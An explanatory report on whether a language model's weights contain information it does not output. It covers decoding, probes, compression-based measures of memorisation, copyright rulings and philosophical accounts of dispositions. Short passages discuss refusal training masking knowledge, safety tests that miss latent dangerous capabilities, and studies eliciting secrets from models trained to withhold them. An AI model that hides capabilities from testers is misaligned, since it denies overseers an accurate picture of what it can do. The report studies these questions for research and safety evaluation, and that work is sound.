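# Information in Neural Network Weights That the Network Does Not Output

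## Weights, activations and outputs, and what the question asks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well on many examples. A language model is a neural network for text. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), an explainer for linguists and statisticians, defines it as a model that assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. Such a model may have learned a fact, a page of a novel or a skill during training and yet never show it in ordinary use. This report is about whether the weights then "contain" what the model learned.

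The word "contains" is harder to apply to weights than to a text file. A sentence in a text file has a definite place where anyone can read it, but nobody can read a sentence in a model's weights that way. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a law article by a lawyer and a computer scientist, points out that even a model's builders typically don't know which information it has retained, or where. Any claim that a model contains something therefore depends on a procedure for extracting it, and different procedures justify different claims.

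### A model trained on one sentence

Suppose a company trains a small language model on a large pile of documents, and one of them includes the sentence "Mira Holt was born in Turku." Mira Holt is invented; Turku is a city in Finland. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word can count as one token.)

During training, the model receives "Mira Holt was born in" and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. At first it might give Turku, the word that actually came next, a probability of one in ten thousand. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would raise that probability, and moves the weight a little in that direction. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of visual lessons, compares the weights to dials on a very big machine that change the next-word probabilities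 when turned. Because the model uses the same weights for every sentence, the adjustment for Mira Holt also slightly changes what it computes about everyone else, and later adjustments for other people may undo part of it. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and no line in the file that stores them reads "Turku".

When somebody types "Where was Mira Holt born?", the model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its weights to produce new ones. These intermediate numbers are the activations. *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a count of 16,384 numbers per word for a large version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. A passage of 1,000 words therefore starts out as more than sixteen million activations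 in the first layer alone. The weights stay the same for every input, but the activations are specific to each run. A fact stored in the weights during training affects the activations only if the input leads the model to use it.

The last layer yields the probabilities. Suppose they are 0.55 for Helsinki, 0.30 for Turku, 0.10 for Tampere, 0.02 for Oulu and 0.03 for everything else. *Large Language Models*, an open textbook chapter from the CAUL OER Collective, explains that choosing a word is a separate step. If the program samples, it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, and over many runs about three answers in ten will be Turku. If it uses greedy decoding, it takes the most likely word, so the answer is Helsinki every time (leaving aside small differences between machines). The weights are the same in both cases. "Output" can mean either the text or the probabilities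 behind it, and someone who sees only the text sees much less than someone who also sees the probabilities. Commercial services like ChatGPT also put filters around the model, which may block a passage the model has generated.

For answers longer than a word, the model's probability for the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

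where $q$ is the question, $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This has an awkward consequence. Suppose the model starts its answer with "In" with probability 0.6 and with "Turku" with probability 0.4, and that after "In" it gives Helsinki 0.5, Turku 0.3 and Tampere 0.2. Greedy decoding takes "In", then "Helsinki". But the complete answer "In Helsinki" has a probability of only 0.30, against 0.40 for plain "Turku" and another 0.18 for "In Turku". The model puts 58 per cent of its probability on the right town and prints the wrong one.

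Later the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, here a few thousand conversations in which an assistant declines to discuss private individuals. When asked about Mira Holt, the model now writes a polite refusal, and the probability of Turku drops to almost nothing. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may have destroyed whatever information they held about Turku, but the refusal would read the same if fine-tuning had left that information in place and changed only what the model does with it.

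Suppose a second team then fine-tunes the model again and gets the answer "Turku". This is good evidence that the earlier weights contained the information if the team's data covered only other people and other towns, but it shows nothing about those weights if the data mentioned that Mira Holt came from Turku. With any method of extracting information from a model, we have to subtract what the method itself supplied before attributing the rest to the weights.

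### When a model does not output a fact

Go back to the model before any fine-tuning, and suppose greedy decoding gives "Helsinki". A tester concludes that the model doesn't know where Mira Holt was born. Quite different states of the model would have produced that answer, among them these:

| State of the model | Probability of Turku | Probability of Helsinki | "Turku" answers to expect in 1,000 samples |
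|---|---|---|---|
| Turku practically never sampled | 0.000001 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Turku sampled rarely | 0.01 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Turku likely but outranked | 0.30 | 0.55 | 300 |

Whether an answer counts as "never" in the top row depends partly on how many samples the tester draws. The final step of a standard language model gives every word in the vocabulary some probability above zero, so no answer is impossible. If Turku does not appear in a thousand samples, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 0.003.

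An answer that is rarely sampled is easy to miss but can still matter. If the probability of "Turku" is 0.01, asking once will fail to produce it 99 times in 100, but asking a hundred times will produce it at least once with a probability of about 63 per cent. If the answer were a private telephone number and a million people asked, about ten thousand of them would get it. By contrast, greedy decoding never outputs the outranked answer, but anyone who can see the probabilities will find it in second place.

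The table cannot show one other state, because the probabilities don't reveal it. The model might give Turku a probability of one in a million, no higher than a dozen other Finnish towns, and might favor neither answer when asked whether "Turku" or "Pori" is correct. A score computed from its activations might still rank Turku first. Researchers usually compute such a score with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations.

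Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define this idea in *Inside-Out*. They distrust single answers as a test of knowledge because an answer can change with the wording of the question or the method of choosing words. One correct answer also doesn't show that the model would accept a rewording, such as "the city of Turku", or reject every wrong answer. They instead pair each correct answer with each plausible but incorrect one, score both, and count the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If the output probabilities are 0.30 for Turku, 0.55 for Helsinki, 0.10 for Tampere and 0.02 for Oulu, they rank two of the three pairs correctly. A score from the activations that places Turku first ranks all three correctly.

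A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, in their sense, if some score computed from its internals does better on average than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a margin too wide to be chance. Beating every output score is a strict requirement, and in practice one can only test the obvious ones, such as the probability of the answer itself or the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked to check it. In any ranking test, the tester may also have supplied the name "Turku", so the model only has to rank the names it is given, which is less than coming up with the name.

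### What it can mean to contain one

In the weakest sense, the weights contain the fact if someone could in principle work it out from the file. Training on the sentence changed the weights slightly, so an analyst with unlimited time, the rest of the training documents and the exact training recipe could retrain the model once for each town in Finland and see which version reproduced the file. In this sense the weights may contain almost everything in the training text, even if the model could never use it.

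In a stronger sense, information is present only if someone could recover it with little effort. An encrypted letter contains its message in the weak sense, but a reader without the key can't practically distinguish it from noise. The effort required depends on who is looking and what they already have. Compression theory can measure part of this effort through code length, the number of bits needed to record the sentence with the help of the model's predictions.

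Another question is whether the model uses the fact in its own computation. Suppose a user asks which river runs through the town where Mira Holt was born, and the model answers "the Aura", which is right for Turku. If the model relied on the sentence it trained on to reach that answer, it used the fact even though the word "Turku" never appears. An outsider being able to extract the fact easily doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, because a probe can detect a trace in the activations that no later step of the computation uses.

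In the sense closest to everyday talk about knowledge, a model has the information if it would state the fact when asked suitably. This can be true of a model that is never asked that way. The fine-tuned model that refuses might be an example, with its refusal training acting as what philosophers call a mask, something that stops a power from showing without removing it. Whether a model has the information in this sense depends largely on what counts as asking suitably. A question that ends "...was it Turku?" gives the answer away, so a bare yes is weak evidence that the model would have stated the fact without the hint.

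These senses do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. The refusing model could perhaps name the river but never the town. A model that has learned the sentence by rote might complete "Mira Holt was born in" correctly every time and still be unable to name the river.

### What turns on the difference

A model's ordinary answers are a poor guide to what it could do. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) uses "capability" for what a model can reconstruct under targeted questioning and "expression" for what it generates under standard conditions. A safety tester who looks only at expression may approve a model with a dangerous ability that a determined user could bring out. If the company publishes the weights, that user can also fine-tune them. The weakest sense of "containing" information hardly matters for this purpose, because a recipe that takes centuries of computing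 to recover is no threat.

The standard is stricter for privacy. If the sentence gives Mira Holt's home address and she asks the company to delete it, the company can show that its model no longer states the address, but somebody else might still be able to get it from the weights. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that nobody can query a model for all the training data it has memorised, so the company has no general check to run. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that memorised data remain in the model even when a prompt that can produce them does not always do so.

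Their argument is mainly about copyright, where courts have already had to decide what counts as a copy. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. Euronews' *German court rules AI music generator Suno broke copyright rules* (2026) reported in August that the Munich court had also ruled against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that the model copies the songs because people can get the originals out of it, and likened the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. The question has large financial consequences because, if the weights are a copy, downloading them makes another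 copy, even if no one ever asks the model for a lyric.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object that reconstructing training data with a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. They compare extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text, to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may carry information about what the person saw, but a separate step turns that information into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction has no separate step, since the model under study generates the text itself, and that a sound procedure rules out the prompt as the source. They seem right on the technical point when a short prompt yields a long passage. The objection is stronger when the person prompting the model supplies much of the text or has to pick the right version out of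 thousands of attempts.

Whether such text is legally a "copy" is a separate question. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to say that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward, which is close to the low-effort sense above, though they are not happy with that as policy. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe a much broader theory, on which a model is a copy of each work it can produce, whether or not it ever does. Taken literally, this would make a model that gives every word some probability a copy of every book written in its vocabulary, including those not yet written, so the theory needs a threshold.

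What a model writes can be an unreliable guide to the information it contains. A model that wrongly answers "Helsinki" may have no trace of Turku in it, or its activations may favour Turku. The remedy is to teach the model the fact in the first case and to find a better way of bringing it out in the second. An answer of "I don't know" is even more ambiguous, because training can teach a model to withhold information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models trained to withhold information, such as a secret word, partly by looking for the secret in their activations.

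Compression theory and the philosophy of dispositions come next, because they make the terms "in principle", "cheaply" and "if asked suitably" from the last few pages precise enough to use. The report then turns to the evidence, starting with experiments in which researchers plant invented facts in training data, so they know exactly what went in, and test how much of it they can measure or recover afterwards. Extraction studies compare a model's output with the original training text. Other studies ask for one fact in many ways to see how the answers and their probabilities change with the wording, while probing studies examine activations instead of answers. Some researchers alter the weights, by fine-tuning or direct editing, and observe how the model's behavior changes, though the alteration may have added the information that later came out. The last group of studies tests models that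 withhold information. Investigators try to draw out a secret, and the people who set the test can check whether they got it right.

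## What compression theory says about information in weights

### Prediction and code length

File compression gives short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content. A language model produces the probabilities this requires, so a good language model combined with a small program called an arithmetic coder is a good compressor.

The model in the example above gives Helsinki a probability of 0.55, Turku 0.30, Tampere 0.10 and so on. A sender and a receiver both have this model, and the sender wants to transmit "Turku" in as few bits as possible. Each of them lays the towns end to end along the line from 0 to 1, giving every town a stretch as long as its probability. Helsinki takes up 0 to 0.55 and Turku 0.55 to 0.85. The sender then needs a string of bits whose range lies entirely within Turku's stretch. The string 101 works because, as a binary fraction, it covers 0.625 to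 0.75. The receiver finds that range inside Turku's stretch and decodes "Turku". If more words follow, both sides divide Turku's stretch among the possible next words and repeat the process.

The stretch for a complete text is exactly as long as the probability the model gives that text, and picking out a stretch of length $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is the code length:

$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

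*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, gives the same sum and notes that the compressed size depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that rounding adds at most about two bits to the whole message, which matters for a single word ("Turku" took three bits instead of 1.74) but is negligible for a book. They also point out that training a language model minimises this same code length, averaged over the training text, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

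Suppose that Mira Holt's birthplace is one of 1,024 towns, all equally likely without the model. Naming the right town then takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If the trained model gives that town a probability of 1/4, naming it takes only 2 bits, so the model has supplied 8 bits about the fact. Greedy decoding may still never print the right town, because if the remaining probability of 3/4 is all on Helsinki, it prints "Helsinki" every time. If the model instead gives the right town a probability of 1/4,096, naming it takes 12 bits, which is 2 more than without the model, so the model has supplied −2 bits.

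Some of the 8 bits may come from general knowledge rather than from the sentence about Mira Holt. A model trained on a lot of text about Finland might give the larger towns a higher probability for anybody. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate the two contributions with a reference model, which represents what can be predicted from general patterns alone. Their example is a training text that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic would give the answer a short code without having seen it, so a short code doesn't prove memorisation. If a reference model that never saw the sentence about Mira Holt gives Turku a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, then 6 of the 8 bits are general knowledge and 2 are specific to the sentence.

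General patterns learned from one kind of data can help compress very different kinds. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. The model is very unlikely to have memorised the recordings, but its weights still provided information about them, in the sense that someone who has the weights can encode the recordings in fewer bits.

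### Information about one particular text

Nobody can list all possible novels and give each a fair probability, so a novel has no obvious counterpart to the "10 bits without the model". Kolmogorov complexity provides one. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity $K(x)$ of a text $x$ as the length in bits of the shortest computer program, together with any input it needs, that prints $x$ and then stops. Ten thousand ones have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about ten thousand bits, because no program much shorter than the record would print it.

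Now let the program read a file of weights $w$ while it runs, and write $K(x \mid w)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ with this help. The information that the weights hold about the text is the saving:

$$I(x : w) = K(x) - K(x \mid w)$$

If a poem takes 5,000 bits to describe from scratch and 200 bits to describe given the weights, the weights hold 4,800 bits about it. Morris and colleagues use this difference as their basic definition of memorisation, then subtract the part that a reference model could also supply.

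The program may use the weights in any way that works, including running the model normally, reading its activations, or reversing part of the fine-tuning. The output probabilities of the assistant that refuses to discuss private individuals now give thousands of birthplaces very long codes. But if a short program could switch off the refusals and recover the birthplaces, $K(x \mid w)$ would be small and the weights would still contain them. The code length that Morris and colleagues compute from output probabilities is an upper limit on $K(x \mid w)$, and it misses information that only other programs could extract.

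The numbers are approximate because no program can compute $K(x)$ in general, and a practical compressor only sets an upper limit on it. When one such limit is subtracted from another, a poor estimate of $K(x)$ overstates the information in the weights, and a poor estimate of $K(x \mid w)$ understates it. Delétang and colleagues' figures for the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia show how much the choice of compressor can matter. The common compressor gzip reduces the file to 323 megabytes, the stronger LZMA2 to 230, and Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, to 89 (not counting the weights). The estimate of what Llama's weights hold about these pages is therefore 234 megabytes when measured against gzip, but 141 when measured against LZMA2.

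The other is that $K(x)$ depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi show that switching languages changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is negligible for a library, but it can far exceed the 10 bits of a birthplace, so a statement like "the complexity of Turku is 10 bits" has no fixed meaning. It is better to choose the method of description in advance for a single short fact, as with the list of 1,024 towns.

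Claude Shannon's older theory measures shared information differently. His mutual information is

$$I(X ; W) = H(X) - H(X \mid W)$$

where $H$, the entropy, is the average code length for the output of a random source under the best possible code. The capital letters matter. $X$ is the whole range of training sets the company might have used, with a probability for each, and $W$ is the range of weights that training might have produced. Morris and colleagues note that an investigator has only one training set and one model, from which nobody can calculate an entropy.

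Shannon's measure can also fail to show whether the weights hold a particular text. Suppose the company tosses a coin to choose which of two novels to train its model on. The source has two possible values, so the mutual information between text and weights can't exceed 1 bit, even if the model can recite the whole novel. That bit only identifies which novel the company used. By Kolmogorov's measure, the weights of such a model contain information about the novel equal to nearly its whole complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Kolmogorov, who thought the probabilistic definition suited "a stream of congratulatory telegrams" but saw no clear way to apply it to a novel. *Enumerable Distributions, Randomness, Dependence* (2012) makes the same point about Shakespeare's plays, which have no realistic model of how they came about.

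The two theories agree on average when a known, computable random source produced the data. Researchers can meet this condition by training a model on invented facts drawn at random. Shannon's formula then applies directly, and they use it to measure how many bits each weight can store.

### Pi, prompts and keys

Suppose every string of digits appears somewhere in pi, so that pi contains every book ever written, as people sometimes say. To find a particular ten-digit telephone number in pi, a reader needs its position. The number will typically first appear somewhere around the ten billionth digit, so writing down its position takes about ten digits, which is no shorter than writing down the number itself.

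An address in the digits of pi is sometimes shorter than the text it locates. For example, six nines in a row begin at the 762nd decimal place, so a three-digit address yields six digits of text. But the thousand addresses of up to three digits can locate at most a thousand of the million six-digit strings. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) state that $m$ bits can distinguish at most $2^m$ different texts, whatever the code. So fewer than one in a thousand texts can have a description even 10 bits shorter than the text itself, because $2^{-10}$ is about one in a thousand. The program that generates pi is short, and any information in the retrieved text beyond what that program contains comes from the address.

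The same calculation applies to books that a language model could in principle write. If the model gives a novel a probability of $2^{-1,000,000}$, sampling it would take about $2^{1,000,000}$ attempts, and identifying the successful attempt would take about a million bits. If an ordinary compressor can also reduce the novel to a million bits, the weights have supplied no information about it. If the model has memorised the novel and gives it a probability of $2^{-2,000}$, identifying the attempt takes only about 2,000 bits, so the weights have supplied the 998,000 bits that the compressor would still need.

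The rule behind these examples follows from the definition. Suppose a method of extraction consists of a program $d$ and some extra input $p$, which could be a prompt, a key or the number of the attempt that worked. If $d$ and $p$ together with the weights print $x$, they are one way of describing $x$ with the help of the weights, and the shortest way can't be longer. Writing $|d|$ and $|p|$ for their lengths in bits, and ignoring the constant that depends on the programming language,

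$$K(x \mid w) \le |d| + |p|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(x:w) \ge K(x) - |d| - |p|$$

A successful extraction shows that the weights hold at least the complexity of the text minus the information supplied by the extraction method, including the prompt. A tester who needs a 3,000-bit prompt to extract a 2,000-bit text has therefore shown nothing about the weights. This is a practical problem because a suitable prompt can make a language model produce almost any string. Morris and colleagues raise this objection to tests that count any reproduced text as memorised.

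Charging for the full length of a prompt is often too harsh, though. "Where was Mira Holt born?" takes more bits to write down than "Turku", but it doesn't help anyone guess the town. A fairer comparison hands the same prompt to a decoder that lacks the weights, and credits the weights only with the difference, $K(x \mid p) - K(x \mid p, w)$. For the birthplace among 1,024 towns, the accounts might look like this:

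| What the tester does | Bits the tester brings | Bits still missing | Bits to credit to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the plain question; the model gives the right town 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Adds a hint that leaves 16 towns; the model gives the right one 1/2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Draws 8 answers and picks out the right one | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Draws 1,024 answers and picks out the right one | 10 | 0 | 0 |
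| Asks "Was it Turku?" and the model says yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The credits are minimums, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean that the weights contain no information about the answer. The rows with repeated draws assume that the tester fixed the random numbers for sampling beforehand. If the tester searches through random seeds until the right town appears, the chosen seed also counts as information the tester supplied.

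The full size of a compressed message also includes the decoder. In the Wikipedia test, Llama 2 compressed the text to 8.9 per cent of its size, but the receiver already had the model. When Delétang and colleagues counted the weights as part of the message, the figure rose to 1,408.9 per cent, because 7 billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes and the text takes up only one. The weights must be counted if the goal is to send Wikipedia in as few bits as possible. A study of what the weights hold can leave them out, since they are the thing being examined, but it must count any further machinery, such as a probe. A probe with a million adjustable numbers could itself store Mira Holt's birthplace if it were fitted to her alone, but not if it were fitted only on data about other people.

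### Information that takes too long to extract

Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program but ignores how long it runs, which causes a problem with encrypted files. Suppose a 256-bit key unlocks a file containing a one-megabyte message, about 8 million bits. The key and the decryption program are tiny compared with the message, so subtracting their lengths still leaves nearly all 8 million bits attributed to the file. (If the key were random and as long as the message, as in a one-time pad, the subtraction would correctly leave nothing.) Even without the key, a short program could try every possible key until readable text appeared. The file therefore holds the message by this measure, even though no existing computer could finish the search.

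The same goes for an analyst who retrains the Mira Holt model once for every town in Finland and looks for matching weights. The program is short, but it would take far too long to run. A theory of practical risk therefore has to limit the observer's computing time.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by naming in advance the set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods the observer may use. Each method takes some evidence $X$, or no evidence at all, and returns probabilities for the answer $Y$. Usable information is the number of bits by which the evidence shortens the observer's average code, when the observer uses the best permitted method in each case:

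$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no evidence, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest average code length that permitted methods can reach or approach. The definition also requires that an observer can always ignore the evidence, so having evidence never raises the infimum.

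Let $Y$ be the birthplaces of many people, each equally likely to be any of 1,024 towns, and let $X$ be the activations when the model reads a question about each person. Without the activations, the observer needs 10 bits per person. If the best linear probe (one that converts fixed weighted sums of the activations into probabilities) reduces this to 4 bits, the activations contain 6 usable bits for an observer limited to linear probes. A larger network trained to read the same activations might find 9. When $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible method, usable information becomes Shannon's mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative when the activations mislead the probe about one person. For Mira Holt, it would be 10 bits minus the number the probe still needs.

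Computation can increase usable information, even though it can't increase Shannon's mutual information. By the data processing inequality, $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any computation $t$ on the evidence $X$. But decrypting a message makes it more useful, and Xu and colleagues' measure reflects this. For an observer who can read ordinary language but can't break codes, the encrypted text has close to zero usable bits and the decrypted text has many.

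The inequality holds in Shannon's theory because an unlimited observer could always compute $t$ unaided, so computing it for them adds nothing. A limited observer may be unable to compute $t$. Suppose two of the activations are each 0 or 1 at random, and the answer to some question is "yes" exactly when they differ. Together they determine the answer, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information with it. A linear probe can do no better than fifty-fifty with them, so they hold no usable information for that observer. If a later layer computes whether the two numbers differ and stores the result in a third activation, the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that activations can carry a lot of information about something but little that a simple observer can use, if the encoding is highly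 nonlinear.

Whether activations "contain" a fact depends on the observer, so a claim that they do is incomplete unless it specifies which probe would find the fact. A powerful observer with few examples can memorise them and appear to find information that isn't there. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this error that tightens as the number of examples grows and loosens as the permitted methods become more complex. A simple probe will miss more information, but its findings are easier to trust.

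### Structure and randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the time limit into the compression problem itself. They look for the program $P$ that minimises the length of the program plus the average length of the data encoded with it,

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]$$

among programs that run within a fixed time. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that an observer with that much time can learn from it. The remaining code length is its time-bounded entropy, which looks like pure chance to that observer.

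Finzi and colleagues' test case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from real coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the string's Shannon entropy is 256 bits. They prove, assuming that such generators exist, that for a fast observer the time-bounded entropy (how random the string looks) comes close to the string's full length, while the epiplexity (how much there is to learn from it) stays close to a small constant.

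Another example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games. A short program containing the rules, the training procedure and the random seed would regenerate AlphaZero's weights exactly, so by Kolmogorov's measure they hold very little information. Yet AlphaZero plays better than any human. Its weights store the result of an enormous computation, which their owner no longer has to repeat. Similarly, some of a language model's abilities may be consequences of its training text that were worked out during training and that nobody had written down.

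Epiplexity measures the learnable structure in a whole body of data, so it is a poor guide to whether weights hold one isolated fact. A random telephone number that occurs once in the data takes as many bits to store in the program as it saves in the encoded data, so the best program need not include it. If the number occurs in a hundred documents, storing it once saves ninety-nine repetitions. Training doesn't find the best program, however, and a real network may store a number that occurred only once. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learned will help with any particular new task.

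### Explicit for whom?

Well before these measures existed, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1990) asked much the same question in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* In his example, "the cube root of 125" represents the number 5 only implicitly, and computing the root makes it explicit. On this view, information is more explicit the less work it takes to extract, so the same string of symbols can be more explicit for a reader who knows the cubes by heart than for one who has to compute the root.

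According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh counts information as explicit only if the system can read it in constant time, meaning time that doesn't grow with the amount of material. This is a strict test, since a long English sentence takes longer to understand than a short one, and few people would call its meaning implicit for that reason. Without the constant-time requirement, Kirsh's idea is close to Xu and colleagues' measure, except that they let an investigator choose the observer, while Kirsh is interested in what the system that has the information can do with it.

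Steiner thinks this approach confuses access with representation. If being easy to use is enough, then knowledge stored in a network's connection weights counts as explicit even while the network isn't using it. But the same weights store many facts at once, and no separate part of them stands for any single fact. Steiner would call a fact explicit only when a distinct structure, whose function is to carry that fact, is active at that moment. By that standard, the sentence about Mira Holt is never explicit in the weights, though it might become explicit in the activations while the model works out an answer. Steiner grants that what the weights store can still affect what the system does. His objection seems right about the word "explicit", but ease of access is still more useful to measure for a safety tester who wants to know whether a user could get a dangerous recipe out of the model.

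Code length and usable information don't depend on what the model does with the information. Suppose someone replaces the last bit of each of Llama 2's 7 billion weights with a bit from a secret archive. The changes are so small that the model would probably answer much as before, but its weights would now hold up to 875 megabytes of the archive, which a short program could read out in minutes. By every measure in this section, the weights contain this information and it is easy to extract. But no calculation in the model depends on the archive's contents, and it would be odd to say that the model knows any of them.

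Some researchers define knowledge by what an observer can recover. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model knows whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear observer can predict the conclusion's validity from the model's activations. This definition is clear and easy to test, though they note that a network does not necessarily use what a probe can decode. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which proposes a measure of what fine-tuning writes into a model. They use "information" to mean an improvement in prediction under a particular training procedure, and they explicitly make no claim about meaning.

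In the example of the 1,024 towns, the model that gives Turku a probability of 1/4 and Helsinki 3/4 supplies 8 of the 10 bits, but it answers "Helsinki" every time. It might output "Turku" if the question were in Finnish or if it reasoned briefly first, or it might output "Helsinki" however the question was asked. The count is 8 bits in either case, because it is calculated from the probabilities for one wording of the question.

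## Dispositions: having a power without showing it

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. Anyone who thinks the model would output "Turku" if the question were in Finnish is attributing a disposition to it, even if nobody ever asks in Finnish.

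Some researchers define a model's knowledge this way. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) equates it with a capability to produce factual outputs for inputs about the real world. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines it as information the model has stored about its training data, abstracted from the original wording. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the fine-tuned model that refuses to discuss private individuals. If Mira Holt's birthplace is still in its weights, the model has stored it, but it is less clear whether the model has a capability to produce it, because it never does.

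### What would happen if someone struck it

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to $M$ when $C$ if and only if it would $M$ if $C$ were the case. A glass that would break if struck is therefore disposed to break when struck, and a model that would write "Turku" if asked about Mira Holt is disposed to write it when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) names Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the supporters of this analysis. Most philosophers who work on dispositions now reject it because of three thought experiments.

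C. B. Martin's example is an electrical wire, which is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. He imagines a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the simple analysis implies that it is live, although it is dead. If the device works in reverse, it makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, and the analysis wrongly implies that the wire was already dead.

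Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird describe a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. Unlike the electro-fink, the packing leaves the disposition unchanged and blocks the process that would lead from the blow to the break. Johnston calls such a thing a masker, or mask.

The last example comes from David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam, who is within earshot, tears apart any dish that makes that sound. If someone struck the dish, it would end up broken, even though styrofoam isn't fragile. The Hater is a mimicker, something that makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks.

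Lewis tried to repair the analysis by including the intrinsic property that helps cause the object's response. An intrinsic property depends only on the thing itself, so a perfect copy in different surroundings would share it. In a fragile glass, the relevant property is presumably something about its molecular structure. Slightly simplified, the revised analysis is that $x$ is disposed to $M$ when $C$ if and only if $x$ has an intrinsic property $B$ such that, if $C$ happened and $x$ kept $B$ for long enough, $C$ and $B$ would together cause $x$ to $M$.

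This gives the right answer for both wires. The live wire has free electrons, and if it kept its conducting structure when touched, it would conduct. The dead wire has no suitable property until the device supplies one. Lewis also considered a glass with only half of what fragility requires, where the blow would supply the other half. The full version excludes this glass by requiring $B$ to be a complete cause as far as the object's own properties are concerned.

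The packed glass is still a problem, because it would keep its molecular structure throughout the blow and still not break. Lewis thought the remedy was to describe each disposition more carefully. A poison, for example, is something disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote. The difference between saying this and saying that the antidote masks the poison might be only one of "book-keeping". Lewis treats the Hater similarly, since fragile things break by a certain direct process and the dish doesn't. But some dispositions don't require a direct process. HIV kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and we still call it lethal.

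Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, reports that few philosophers have followed Lewis in setting masks aside. He tries to repair the analysis with the idea that the stimulus should affect the response only through the causal basis $B$.

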